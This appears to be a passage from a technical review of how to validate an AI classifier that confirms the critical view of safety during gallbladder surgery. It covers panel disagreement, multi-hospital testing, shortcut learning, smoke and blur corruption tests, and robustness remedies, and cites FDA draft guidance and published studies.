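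The Bern operations had a median length of 54 minutes, compared with 34 in Cholec80, and the longest took more than six hours. In 68 videos the surgeons also performed another procedure, such as removing part of the liver. In 47 they took X-ray images of the bile ducts, and in 26 they drained the gallbladder first, usually because it was inflamed. Cholec80 contains none of these stages because its creators left out operations with unusual stages. Its operations also follow a nearly fixed order, while the Bern surgeons often went back and forth between clipping and cutting.

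Kirtac and colleagues then trained several models on 269 of the Bern videos and tested them on 77 others. The models found at least 76% of the frames in each major stage but performed poorly on the rare stages. All the videos came from one hospital, so this was not external validation, but the study shows how much a tidy public data set can leave out.

The SAGES data set is far more varied, but it also leaves out some of the hardest cases. Surgeons donated 1,419 videos and the organisers kept 1,000. They excluded incomplete recordings, recordings without a clear picture before clipping, and all bailouts. In a bailout, the surgeon changes plan because continuing would be unsafe, for example by converting to open surgery or removing only part of the gallbladder.

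Tests of the green mark should include bailouts, operations in which the surgeon recognised the danger and stopped, because a false clearance might have persuaded the surgeon to continue. Bailouts are hard to label because there may be no clip to mark the moment of decision. The protocol can instead count any green mark that appears between the start of dissection and the change of plan.

The SAGES videos also cover only the 90 seconds before the surgeon applies the first clip. A device in the operating room analyzes the whole dissection, and if that takes an hour, errors can occur over a period 40 times as long. Xiang and colleagues note that their error limits do not hold for windows longer than those they calibrated on. Approval tests therefore need complete recordings.

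### What accuracy means when surgeons disagree

The FDA draft asks manufacturers to describe the clinicians who set the reference labels, what they saw, how they settled disagreements and how much their judgements varied. It recommends that each clinician judge without knowing the others' decisions. SAGES found that laboratories had used inconsistent labels before the challenge, often from few annotators or from non-experts. The organisers therefore set an exam in which candidates had to match expert ratings at least 75% of the time. Of the 67 people who took it, 27 passed, and 20 went on to label the videos.

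Even these surgeons often disagreed. In the votes that Xiang and colleagues report, the three raters split over the complete view in 313 of the 1,000 videos, and all three accepted it in only 128. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several raters beyond chance, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It works out at about 0.47 for these votes.

Dayan, Ortenzi and Nizri (2026), in *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation*, report a kappa of 0.58 for agreement among three surgeons on whether the critical view of safety was achieved in 279 operations at one hospital in Tel Aviv. The surgeons were unanimous in 75% of the operations. Each surgeon watched every video twice and gave the same verdict both times in only 82% to 90% of the operations judged to lack the view. The operating surgeon's written report cannot replace such a panel,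 because in 59 of the 72 operations where the panel found the view missing, the report stated that the surgeon had achieved it.

Accuracy here therefore means agreement with the majority of a particular panel. Suppose 40% of all qualified surgeons would accept a view. The majority of a randomly drawn panel would accept it 35% of the time with three surgeons and 27% of the time with nine. A device that matched every label in such a test would match some that a second panel would reverse.

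Claims of expert-level performance need the same care. Alapatt and colleagues conclude that the best systems in the challenge are approaching expert level, partly on the grounds that the top five beat a lower bound for experts by 19 percentage points. But that lower bound is an imaginary rater who takes the minority side in every split vote. The same figures allow a fairer comparison with the average panel member, who agrees with the majority on 91% to 94% of frames, depending on which of the three conditions is being judged. The best system for each condition agrees on 89% to 92%. The systems are close behind the experts, though each expert has a small advantage because their vote helps form the majority.

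A more accurate network would not solve the problem of disputed videos. Xiang and colleagues prove this for panels drawn at random from a larger pool of experts. Among all rules with the same average rate of false confirmations, the rule that finds the most genuine views also wrongly confirms the most disputed ones. Results from their networks fit the theory, but the evidence from 11 related networks is uncertain.

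The test report should therefore give false clearances separately for unanimous and split votes. It should also include a stricter count, in which an operation counts as lacking the view if even one surgeon objects. When a clearance may encourage an irreversible cut, the stricter count is the better basis for the pass mark, although it will make the device look worse and some of the extra errors will be matters of opinion.

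The same panel should label the recordings from every hospital. If each hospital labels its own operations, a difference between raters can look like a difference in how the device performs. The Tel Aviv panel found the view in 74% of operations, while the SAGES panels found it in 27% of videos. The surgeons in Tel Aviv may have been better at achieving the view, since an earlier programme there using the same software had raised the rate from 39% to 69%. Their reviewers may also have been more lenient.

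### What three hospitals can show

The FDA draft states that relying on a single site is generally not appropriate. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites or health care systems "may be appropriate" for clinical validation, and recommends a mix of settings, such as a large academic hospital and a community hospital. Three sites is not a legal minimum, and three may not be enough. Manufacturers that use foreign data have to explain how the patients and medical practice compare with those in the US, so a company with recordings only from Europe would probably need new ones.

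Testing at three hospitals can reveal a device that fails almost everywhere outside its home hospital, but is much less likely to reveal one that fails at only some hospitals. If the green mark were unsafe at one in five US hospitals, three hospitals chosen at random would all miss the problem about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). Even if the device works at all three, the 95% upper limit on the share of hospitals where it fails is 63%. Bringing that limit below 20% takes 14 hospitals without a failure, and below 10% takes 29. Real test sites are also not a random sample, because hospitals that volunteer tend to have good recording equipment and surgeons interested in the technology.

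With a fixed number of recordings, the manufacturer has to choose between more hospitals and more operations at each. Three hundred operations from 30 hospitals give a better estimate of performance at a new hospital than 300 from three, but ten per hospital are too few to judge performance at any one of them. For approval, including more hospitals is usually better.

### Results from surgical tests

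The SAGES challenge had the widest spread of hospitals, with 54 institutions in 24 countries. The main score was mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a system ranks frames that meet a condition above frames that do not. The best team reached 69.1 on the whole test set. The organisers also scored each system on ten subsets, defined by features such as camera maker, country and whether the surgeon used a robot, and took its second-lowest subset score as a measure of robustness. The best robustness score was 59.1, and the team that had reached 69.1 on the whole test set scored 57.7. No design choice was clearly linked to robustness.

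Performance could drop more than this at a new hospital. The organisers appear to have split the videos into training and test sets at random rather than by hospital. Both sets include videos from at least 17 of the 24 countries and from cameras by all eight known makers. The challenge therefore measures how performance varies across familiar kinds of data more than how well models perform on unfamiliar kinds.

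Dayan and colleagues tested a commercial platform from Theator, whose entry ranked first overall in the challenge. The platform analysed videos of consecutive operations after they had finished, and none of the videos had been used to train it. It identified 144 of the 207 operations with the view (70%) and wrongly passed 10 of the 72 without it (14%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 24%). The hospital used the platform to document operations, a less demanding use than guiding a cut. If the platform were used to show a green mark, its 14% error rate would be far above the 1% limit in the invented example.

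Some smaller studies report perfect agreement with experts, including one of 40 operations listed in *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures*. Even with no errors in 40 operations, the true error rate could still be 7%. Dayan and colleagues point out that a similar 40-operation study included only elective patients. *The digital scalpel*, a commentary on surgical AI, observes that nearly all the evidence comes from elective, largely uninflamed cases at single centres, where a good surgeon least needs help. There is also less independent evidence than the number of papers suggests. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* traces many of them to a few linked research programmes.

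*SurgCBVR* (Eslami, Moradi and colleagues, 2026) also gives evidence of losses between data sets, but in the related task of video retrieval. Given a short clip, a system ranks other clips by similarity, and it does well if clips of the same stage of surgery come first. The benchmark contains 76,489 clips from 679 cases. The team removed clips from the same case as the query clip, so a system could not succeed by recognising the patient, and made all clips the same length, so it could not match them by duration.

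For gallbladder removal, systems had to match clips between two data sets, Cholec80 and HeiChole. Across the benchmark, the components the team had trained for retrieval lost up to half their accuracy when the query and the other clips came from different data sets. This suggests that what a network learns about surgical scenes in one data set often doesn't apply to another. The drop in accuracy can't be used to predict how many false clearances a classifier would give, and some of it may be because different teams annotated the data sets.

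### Shortcut learning

A network may perform worse at a new hospital because it never learned the medical task properly. In shortcut learning, it relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no medical connection to it. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) lists known examples of such cues, including chest tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung and rulers they place beside suspicious moles.

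Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave the classic demonstration in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained CNNs on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both, and used images from Indiana only for testing. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

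| Training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

Zech and colleagues trained a network on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on the pooled test images, much higher than at either hospital alone, because 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1% of those from NIH. A network could therefore predict pneumonia fairly well by recognizing the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, and another network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of images from these two sources.

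To check this explanation, the team built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When the rates differed tenfold, its score on the pooled images rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

The table also shows why testing at one external hospital is not enough. The NIH network performed significantly worse at Mount Sinai than on NIH's own patients, but not in Indiana. The Indiana result is weak reassurance, because only 39 patients there had pneumonia and the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 0.81.

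DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, looked for the cues that networks use to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Like many researchers early in the pandemic, they trained networks on positive and negative images from different sources. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. The researchers then swapped the small markers that label the left or right side of an X-ray between images. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and swapping markers changed the output more than swapping random patches of the same size.

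They also found that external validation can miss a shortcut. Their networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. If either was correlated with COVID-19 at both the training hospitals and the new ones, a network could use it and still pass the external test.

Later work found that shortcuts are hard to remove. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, researchers reduced age differences between the groups and cropped the images to the lungs, but the networks still learned to recognise the data source. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* describes a systematic review by Roberts and colleagues, which concluded that none of the COVID-19 imaging models it covered was fit for clinical use.

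Foundation models still have this problem. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 pathology foundation models on images from 34 medical centres. Several models grouped the images more by centre than by biology. For brain scans, *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) attributes foundation models' failures on new data sets to the way they encode images from each data set. But a network that can identify the hospital may not use that information in its decisions. To find out whether it does, testers have to change the suspected cue, leave the medical content alone and see whether the output changes.

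The clip applier is one suspicious cue for the green mark. Surgeons bring it into the picture when they think they are ready, so a network might learn to associate the instrument with the view. The team can test this with recordings in which the applier appears but the view is missing. It can also replace the camera maker's logo in the corner of the picture, or cover the area around the ducts, which should make the mark go out. If the mark stays on when the ducts are covered, the network is relying on something else. A normal result does not rule out a shortcut. *Mask of truth* (2024) reports that covering parts of the image exposed shortcuts in chest X-rays, while overall performance figures gave no sign of them in glaucoma detection.

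### Searching for hidden subgroups

As the hazard analysis showed, the rate of false clearances can be low on average but much higher in operations with misleading anatomy. The team can discover such a difference only if it records the characteristics that might cause it and calculates the rate separately for operations with those characteristics. The table lists characteristics worth recording for the green mark.

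| Characteristic | What to record | How it could affect the green mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inflammation | Grade on the Parkland scale, from 1 (normal) to 5 (most severe) | Swollen or scarred tissue can hide a duct |
| Camera | Maker, model, software version and any fluorescence mode | Colours and sharpness differ from the training videos |
| Surgeon experience | Number of previous gallbladder removals by the person dissecting | Trainees may expose the ducts differently or stop too early |
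| Patient | Age, sex, body mass index, earlier abdominal surgery, unusual ducts | Fat, scars or rare anatomy may be scarce in the training data |

Dayan and colleagues found that the platform performed clearly worse when inflammation was more severe, with an AUC of 0.87 in the 46 milder operations and 0.76 in the 233 more severe ones. For judging whether the surgeon had cleared the hepatocystic triangle, the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.66. However, the platform had also graded the inflammation, so its mistakes could have put some operations in the wrong group. Surgeons who have not seen the device's output should do the grading.

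Error rates may also differ between cameras. Xiang and colleagues' strictest rule produced seven false confirmations among the 238 test videos without the view. Five came from one maker's cameras, which recorded only 36 of those videos. If errors were random, a concentration like this would occur about once in a thousand times. The finding needs confirmation, because the team examined six groups and the camera maker was unknown for 114 of the 300 test videos. A classifier manufacturer that found the same pattern should collect more recordings from the affected cameras before release.

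These characteristics often overlap. A teaching hospital may have trainees, older cameras and sicker patients all at once, so the camera could be the cause of a poor result for trainees. Comparing trainees and experienced surgeons who use the same camera on similar patients helps to separate the causes, but the groups quickly become very small. Checking many subgroups also raises the risk of false alarms. If a team checks 20 unrelated subgroups and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The protocol should list the few subgroups that the hazard analysis identified as dangerous, and set a pass mark for each and include enough operations to test it.

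Errors may also be concentrated in subgroups that nobody thought to record. To find them, the team can mix recordings of false clearances and correct decisions, then ask surgeons who don't know which is which to describe what they see. It can also group the recordings by the network's internal features and look for groups with many errors. Any pattern found this way is tentative until the team checks it on new operations.

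### One broad test or a test at every hospital

Manufacturers would prefer that one broad external test be enough for every hospital, for good practical reasons. At the view rate in the invented example, a hospital that removes 200 gallbladders a year would need about 20 months to collect 299 operations without the view, and several surgeons would have to label them. Most hospitals can't do that, and if they run small tests instead, some will by chance reject a good device or accept a bad one.

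The best surgical evidence for relying on a broad test comes from Xiang and colleagues. They repeatedly set their strictest threshold without any videos from one camera maker or country, then checked it on the group they had left out. The rule wrongly confirmed 5% of the disputed cases in those groups, well within its 10% limit, while the standard method wrongly confirmed 21%. A cautious threshold can evidently carry over to a group not used to set it. But the networks had still trained on videos from the same makers and countries, so an entirely new hospital would be a harder test.

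The argument for local testing is that a hospital can't tell how well a device will work there from its average performance at other hospitals. The pneumonia network did worse at one outside hospital than at another, and nobody could have predicted which from its results at the hospital where it was trained. A hospital may also have a combination of camera, surgeons and patients that no test site had.

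A broad test before approval and a smaller one at each hospital are both necessary because they can detect different problems. Only the broad test can include enough operations to show that false clearances are as rare as 1%. Its results should be listed by site so that buyers can look for a hospital like their own. A local acceptance test can catch a gross failure, such as errors caused by a camera's colours. If the network gives no false clearances in 29 operations without the view, the hospital can rule out a false-clearance rate above 10%. Most hospitals could collect that many such operations in a few months.

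## Testing with smoke, blood, blur and altered images

A classifier that works at many hospitals can still fail in the middle of an operation when image quality drops. Surgeons cut and seal tissue with electric current, which produces smoke. Blood covers the ducts, the lens fogs up and the camera moves. External validation includes some of these moments, but usually too few to show how often the classifier is wrong during them. To find out, testers run a corruption test, in which they degrade images with known labels at several controlled strengths and measure how the errors change.

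### How to run a corruption test

The team first lists what can happen to the picture in the operating room. For the green mark, the list might look like this:

| Degradation | Usual cause | How it develops |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | Cutting or sealing with electric current | Builds up within seconds, drifts, then clears |
| Blood on the tissue | A bleeding vessel | Spreads, and stays until someone rinses it away |
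| Dirty or fogged lens | Splashes, or a cold lens in a warm body | Lasts until someone cleans the lens |
| Defocus | A camera too close to the tissue | Lasts a few seconds |
| Motion blur | Fast camera movement | Comes in short bursts |
| Low light, noise or glare | Distance from the tissue, lamp settings, wet surfaces | Changes with the camera's position |
| Missing or compressed video data | A faulty cable, recorder or network | Appears suddenly as blocks or frozen areas |
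| Altered colours | Settings of the camera's processor | Stays the same for the whole operation |

The team then sets the strength of each simulated effect from recorded footage. For smoke, it can measure the loss of contrast in a few hundred recorded operations and choose one strength that matches typical smoke and another that matches the thickest 5%. Surgeons should compare simulated and real examples side by side and mark the strength at which they would stop and clear the picture. The strengths just below that point matter most, because a surgeon who can almost see the ducts may go ahead and clip.

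The degradation also has to develop over time as it would in an operation. If the software adds new random smoke to every frame, false clearances will often be so brief that the rule requiring three green seconds removes them, but real smoke can cause the same mistake for ten seconds. The team should also add smoke while the mark is on, to check that the mark goes out, and combine degradations that occur together, such as smoke and blood.

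The original labels remain valid for counting false clearances however thick the smoke is, because smoke can't make an incomplete dissection complete. Sensitivity is harder to score because the device should withhold the mark if smoke hides the ducts. Testers should therefore treat missing marks in heavy smoke as a loss of usefulness, not as errors.

Finally, the team runs the clear version of each recording through the device, then the degraded versions, and reports results separately for each type and strength of degradation. The team can reuse the same 299 operations without the view for every simulated condition, as long as nobody uses them to improve the classifier. Requiring the device to pass in every condition makes a good device more likely to fail but doesn't make a bad one more likely to pass, so no statistical correction is needed for testing several conditions.

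### Why an average can hide a dangerous condition

Researchers often condense the results of a corruption test into one number. The usual formula comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They degraded everyday photographs in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and compression, at five strengths each. For each corruption c, they added up a classifier's error rates E at the five strengths and divided the total by the same sum for a reference network, whose error rates are written R here:

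CE_c = (E_1,c + E_2,c + E_3,c + E_4,c + E_5,c) / (R_1,c + R_2,c + R_3,c + R_4,c + R_5,c)

The reference was AlexNet, an early CNN. Dividing a classifier's errors by AlexNet's puts easy and hard corruptions on a similar scale. The mean corruption error is the average of these ratios across the 15 corruptions.

ResNet-50, a later CNN, has a mean corruption error of 77%, so it looks about a quarter better than AlexNet. But its corruption error is 57% for brightness changes and 89% for a blur like frosted glass. Much of the improvement came from better accuracy on clear photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich defined a relative version that first subtracts each network's error rate on clear images, and by that measure they found negligible progress from AlexNet to ResNet.

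Corruption error is useful for ranking networks but would make a poor pass criterion for the green mark. Suppose an older device has a false clearance rate of 5% at each of five strengths of smoke, while a new one has rates of 1%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 18% as the smoke thickens. Both devices' rates add up to 25%, so the new device's corruption error relative to the older one is 1, even though it is dangerous in thick smoke. The formula also counts a withheld mark the same as a false clearance, unless testers calculate it for false clearances alone.

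Averaging over the course of an operation causes a similar problem. In another invented example, testers check the device at random moments in operations without the view. The mark is wrongly on at 2% of moments with a clear picture and at 9% of smoky ones, and smoke fills 15% of the relevant time. The overall rate is:

0.85 × 2% + 0.15 × 9% = 1.70% + 1.35% = 3.05%

With a limit of 5%, the device passes overall but fails in smoke. Its error rate in smoke could rise to 22% before the overall rate exceeded 5%. Even with a clear picture, the device would fail the stricter limit from the harm calculation, which allows a false clearance in at most 1% of operations.

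The manufacturer could use the overall rate to predict the number of injuries only if a false clearance in smoke were no more dangerous than any other and the share of time spent in smoke were the same everywhere. For a surgeon who works in smoke 30% of the time, the overall rate would be 4.1%. Smoke also often comes from attempts to stop bleeding, when the anatomy is hard to make out and a false clearance could do the most damage.

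### Endo-C6

Endo-C6 is the published corruption test closest to what the green mark requires, because it tests classification on surgical video. Rashid, Imam and colleagues described it in August 2026 in *On the Robustness of Temporal Vision-Language Models for Surgical Endoscopy Videos*. They applied six corruptions one at a time, all at the same high strength: defocus, fog, shot noise (the grain of a dark picture), motion blur, packet loss (missing pieces of transmitted video) and surgical smoke.

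The team tested four vision-language models, which learn to match video with text. To classify a clip, such a model compares it with a short phrase for each category and picks the closest. The team used three existing models, SurgVLP, HecVLP and PeskaVLP, without further training. It made the fourth, RobustEndoCLIP, by adjusting just 1,024 trainable values in SurgVLP with up to 16% of the labelled training data from each data set. This adjustment used only clear video.

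The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models had to name the stage of a gallbladder removal.

| Model | Clear | Defocus | Fog | Shot noise | Motion blur | Packet loss | Smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurgVLP | 40.2 | 16.2 | 21.9 | 11.4 | 7.4 | 11.6 | 7.1 |
| HecVLP | 44.4 | 19.0 | 32.5 | 17.1 | 12.8 | 17.4 | 7.3 |
| PeskaVLP | 39.2 | 24.3 | 37.6 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 13.3 | 6.9 |
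| RobustEndoCLIP | 47.1 | 42.1 | 42.9 | 42.7 | 16.8 | 46.3 | 38.9 |

All three existing models were least accurate with smoke, at about 7%, which is half of what random guessing among seven stages would achieve. RobustEndoCLIP was much more accurate with smoke, but its accuracy fell to 17% under motion blur, a weakness that can't be seen from its 38.3% average over the six corruptions.

The other two data sets gave less clear results. On images of the digestive tract, the existing models were right only 14% to 16% of the time even without corruption, so they had little accuracy to lose. RobustEndoCLIP's accuracy fell from 36.5% to 11.4% in smoke. On clear clips of colorectal surgery, the existing models scored below 6% and RobustEndoCLIP scored 26.7%. RobustEndoCLIP scored slightly higher in smoke, at 29.9%, which may mean it relies on something smoke doesn't hide, such as how common each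 action is.

Rashid and colleagues also found that average accuracy was consistently lower when all the frames in a clip were corrupted than when half were. The difference was largest for motion blur, packet loss and smoke. This is a good reason to control how long a degradation lasts as well as how strong it is.

Endo-C6 has several weaknesses as a template for a safety test. It alters images at only one strength, so it can't show where performance starts to decline, and at that strength a surgeon might already have stopped to clear the picture. It doesn't include blood. The gallbladder test set has about 10,000 frames, but they come from only five videos, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

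The comparison also favours RobustEndoCLIP because it had seen labelled examples from the same data sets and the other models had not. LoRA, which adjusts the same model with the same amount of labelled data, is a fairer comparison. On corrupted images of colorectal surgery, LoRA averaged 18.2% and RobustEndoCLIP's method averaged 26.9%, so the method probably did help. Still, the best model named the right stage in only 47% of cases on clear gallbladder video, while systems trained fully for that task reach about 92%. A manufacturer can borrow the design of Endo-C6 but shouldn't use its results to predict how a finished device would perform.

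### Simulated, staged and real degradation

All the corruptions in Endo-C6 are simulated, and a simulation can miss real effects. For example, darkening an image in software doesn't add the noise that a camera produces in poor light. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SegSTRONG-C*, avoided this by creating the degradations physically. They moved two arms of a da Vinci surgical robot in front of animal tissue and recorded the movements. The robot then repeated them while the team added fog from a fog machine, applied fake blood or turned down the camera light, so every degraded frame has a clear counterpart.

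This test measured segmentation, in which the networks had to outline the robot's instruments. The main measure was the Dice score, which rises from 0 to 1 as the predicted and true outlines overlap more. Four networks trained only on clear video averaged 0.89 on clear test video, 0.67 in smoke, 0.65 with blood and 0.44 in low light. They often mistook white patches for instruments in smoke, and they missed parts of the instruments when there was blood or low light. These scores can't be converted into rates of false clearance, and metal instruments are easier to recognise than ducts. The test set also had only three sequences, all filmed with the same arrangement of camera and robot.

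Testing on real footage removes doubt about whether the image defects are realistic. In *Challenges in Implementing Endoscopic Artificial Intelligence*, Jong, Jaspers and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier for detecting early cancer and advanced precancerous changes in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the lining of the gullet. For each of 117 patients, they selected a good, a moderate and a poor video frame of the same place, with quality varying because of ordinary problems such as blur, bad lighting and inadequate cleaning. A CNN trained only on good images had a sensitivity of 85% on the good frames, 62% on the moderate ones and 47% on the poor ones, while its specificity rose from 67% to 83%.

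Poor images therefore made this classifier miss disease more often without raising more false alarms. Testers can't assume that poor images would likewise keep the green mark off more often, which would be the safer error. Smoke that hides a third structure can make a dissection look more complete than it is.

Real footage has its own drawbacks. Jong and colleagues chose the frames by hand, so their results don't show how often such frames occur. Smoke and difficult operations tend to go together, so testers can't easily separate their effects without matched frames. Matched frames are becoming easier to find, at least for smoke. *Seeing Through Smoke* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes 5,817 pairs of smoky and smoke-free images from a da Vinci system, collected to evaluate smoke-removal software.

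A manufacturer should use all three kinds of evidence. Simulation is the only practical way to cover every degradation at every strength. A small staged test on animal tissue can show whether the simulation is realistic. When results conflict, the manufacturer should rely on recordings of real smoky operations. If the false clearance rate is 2% in simulated smoke and 9% in real smoke of similar density, the manufacturer should discard the simulated result.

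### Repeatability, reproducibility and small changes

The FDA draft on AI-enabled devices recommends assessing robustness to reasonably foreseeable changes in the input and the conditions of use, where the risk justifies it. An appendix describes precision studies, which measure how much an output varies between repeated measurements on the same patient. Repeatability is the agreement between measurements taken under the same conditions, and reproducibility is the agreement under different conditions chosen in advance, such as another operator or another unit of the device. The draft adds that image classifiers may be sensitive to small shifts or rotations of the image, changes in light intensity and random noise.

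The draft doesn't expect a precision study for every device. One of its exceptions is a monitor that tracks a patient's changing state, because nobody can measure the same moment twice. The green mark also follows a changing scene, but a recording can be played again. A test based on the passage could have three parts:

1. For repeatability, the team plays each recording ten times into the video input of the same unit. Dropped frames and small differences in timing can change the score even when the recording is identical.
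2. For reproducibility, it plays the recordings into several units and films the same tissue model with each supported camera and processor setting.
3. For small changes, it shifts the image by a few pixels, rotates it by two degrees, changes the brightness by 5% or adds faint noise, one change at a time.

The draft suggests summarising the variation in a score by its standard deviation and its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Both can be small even when the output is unreliable. Suppose a recording without the view has an average score of 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the mark appears when the score reaches 0.70. The coefficient of variation is only 4.5%, but if the variation follows a normal distribution, the mark would appear in about 9% of repetitions.

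The team should therefore also count how often the output changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich call this the flip probability. For m sequences of n slightly different images each, it is the number of times the predicted category changes from one image to the next, divided by m(n − 1). The acceptance criterion for the green mark might be that no small change turns it on in more than 1% of the operations where the view was absent and the mark was originally off. This test can't replace the accuracy tests, because a device that always showed green would have a flip probability of zero. But it takes little work, since no panel of surgeons has to label the recordings.

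*Evaluation of an improved computer-aided detection system for Barrett’s neoplasia* (Jong, van Eijck van Heslinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test a classifier under different processor settings. Current Olympus processors offer 16 combinations of enhancement type and strength, which change the image's sharpness and contrast. Hospitals use different settings, often without the endoscopist knowing. The team reproduced 396 images from 122 patients in all 16 settings and ran two versions of a classifier on them. The newer version, which had been trained on images with the full range of settings, gave more consistent results.

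### Deliberately altered images

Someone who wants a classifier to fail can alter an image to mislead it, and the change can be too small for a person to notice. A corruption test is a poor measure of this danger because it averages performance over degradations that weren't designed to mislead the classifier. A classifier can therefore do well in smoke and still be easy to mislead deliberately. Hendrycks and Dietterich contrast average performance under corruption with adversarial robustness, which is performance under the worst possible change below a given size.

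An attack using altered images is unlikely during an operation. The attacker would need access to the classifier's video feed or the device itself, and anyone with that access could do harm more easily by blanking the screen or displaying a false green mark. The alteration would also have to keep working as the camera and tissue moved. Classifiers that grade recordings after surgery are a more plausible target, because someone whose reputation depends on the grade may handle the file. Tampering with training data or a software update would be harder, but it could affect every hospital that uses the device.

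Manufacturers have to address security even if they think an attack is unlikely. In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers devices with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. Their manufacturers must plan how to find and fix vulnerabilities after release, provide security updates and list the software components in the device. In the EU, the AI Act will add a requirement that AI systems resist manipulation.

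The FDA draft lists altered inputs and poisoned training data among the security risks of AI devices. It calls for at least fuzz testing, in which testers feed the device malformed data, and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into it. Malformed video should switch the green mark off and leave the surgeon's own picture unaffected. Neither test necessarily shows whether a well-formed but altered image would mislead the network, so specialists should test this separately if the security analysis finds that an attacker could reach the video. The draft suggests strict checks on incoming data and training on altered images, but notes that such training can reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

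Formal methods can go further than testing. For a given image and a precisely defined set of changes, they can sometimes prove that no change in the set would alter the output. The set is usually narrow, such as changes of at most 1% in each pixel's brightness. Smoke changes many pixels by far more than that, so the proof wouldn't cover it. The proof also applies only to the images the team checked, and is much harder to obtain for large networks. Some methods for large networks guarantee stability only with high probability. Most importantly, a stable output can still be wrong. If the classifier gives a false clearance on the original image, the proof guarantees that it will also give one after any change in the set.

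### How much the remedies help

The best measurements of remedies for smoke, blood and low light come from the staged recordings of 2024. The table gives Dice scores for outlining instruments. U-Net is a widely used CNN for segmentation. Augmentation means training on altered copies of the training images.

| Approach | Clear | Blood | Smoke | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net trained on clear video | 0.941 | 0.705 | 0.660 | 0.575 |
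| The same with general augmentation | 0.957 | 0.791 | 0.890 | 0.697 |
| With general augmentation and training on all conditions | 0.959 | 0.951 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| SAM 2, a large pretrained model | 0.910 | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.437 |
| Best challenge entry for each condition | 0.971 | 0.942 | 0.966 | 0.910 |

General augmentation, such as changing contrast or rotating images, removed most of the performance loss in smoke without reducing performance on clear video. It helped less with blood and low light. Also training on degraded video removed nearly all of the loss for smoke and blood, but required a lot of it. Ding and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off only when there was more than roughly half as much degraded video as clear video.

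The SegSTRONG-C challenge organisers gave the ten teams no training video degraded by blood, smoke or low light, but the teams knew they would be tested on these conditions. Five teams added artificial smoke to their training images and averaged 0.94 in smoke. Two teams that had similar scores on clear video but didn't add smoke averaged 0.85. Other differences between the networks may explain part of the gap. The winning scores also don't show how the networks would handle an unannounced type of degradation.

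SAM 2 is a general model for outlining objects in video, trained on a large and varied collection. In *Performance and Non-adversarial Robustness of the Segment Anything Model 2*, Shen, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested it on the same staged recordings without training it on surgical images. It did much better than the plain U-Net with blood and smoke but worse in low light. The researchers helped it by using the correct outlines to mark points on and off the instruments in the first frame. The green mark would have no such help during an operation. Two versions of the original SAM adapted to medical images did worse than SAM 2 with smoke and blood, so medical training doesn't guarantee robustness.

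Another remedy gives the classifier a simplified description of the scene instead of the video. In a 2024 digital-twin study, Ding and colleagues classified surgical stages using outlines of the gallbladder, specimen bag and instruments, together with estimates of depth. On ten videos with altered hue, brightness and contrast, this method was 80.3% accurate, about 4 percentage points better than a transformer that used the video directly. On clear video, it was 85.5% accurate, about 7 points worse than the transformer. If these differences held in practice, using the description would improve overall accuracy only when more than about 63% of the footage was degraded in this way. When the team gave the transformer both the video and the description, it reached 79.4% on the altered videos, but the paper doesn't report its accuracy on clear ones.

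The digital twin scored 99.8% on recordings of practice operations on pig tissue, where the ordinary transformer had failed almost completely. But those recordings contain only one stage, so a system that always named that stage would score 100%. The digital twin also needed a person to point out each object when it first appeared. The study didn't test smoke or blood.

The Barrett's studies suggest that, for classifying real images, remedies work best together. Jong and colleagues' first classifier had an AUC of 71% on the poor frames. Training on more varied video frames raised it to 76%, as did pretraining on five million endoscopic images, though neither gain was statistically significant. Replacing the CNN with a newer design that includes a transformer lowered it to 64%. All three changes together raised the AUC to 85% and sensitivity from 47% to 78%. A manufacturer that only switches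 to a newer network may therefore make its device less robust.

Software can also remove smoke before the classifier sees the image. *SurgiATM* (2025) reports moderate improvements in outlining instruments. In *LapaFM* (2026), smoke removal restored polyp detection almost to its level on clear images, but polyp classification recovered only partly, probably because fine detail was lost. The green mark also depends on fine detail, so it may have the same problem. A cleaned image may also look convincing where the software has guessed what was behind the smoke.

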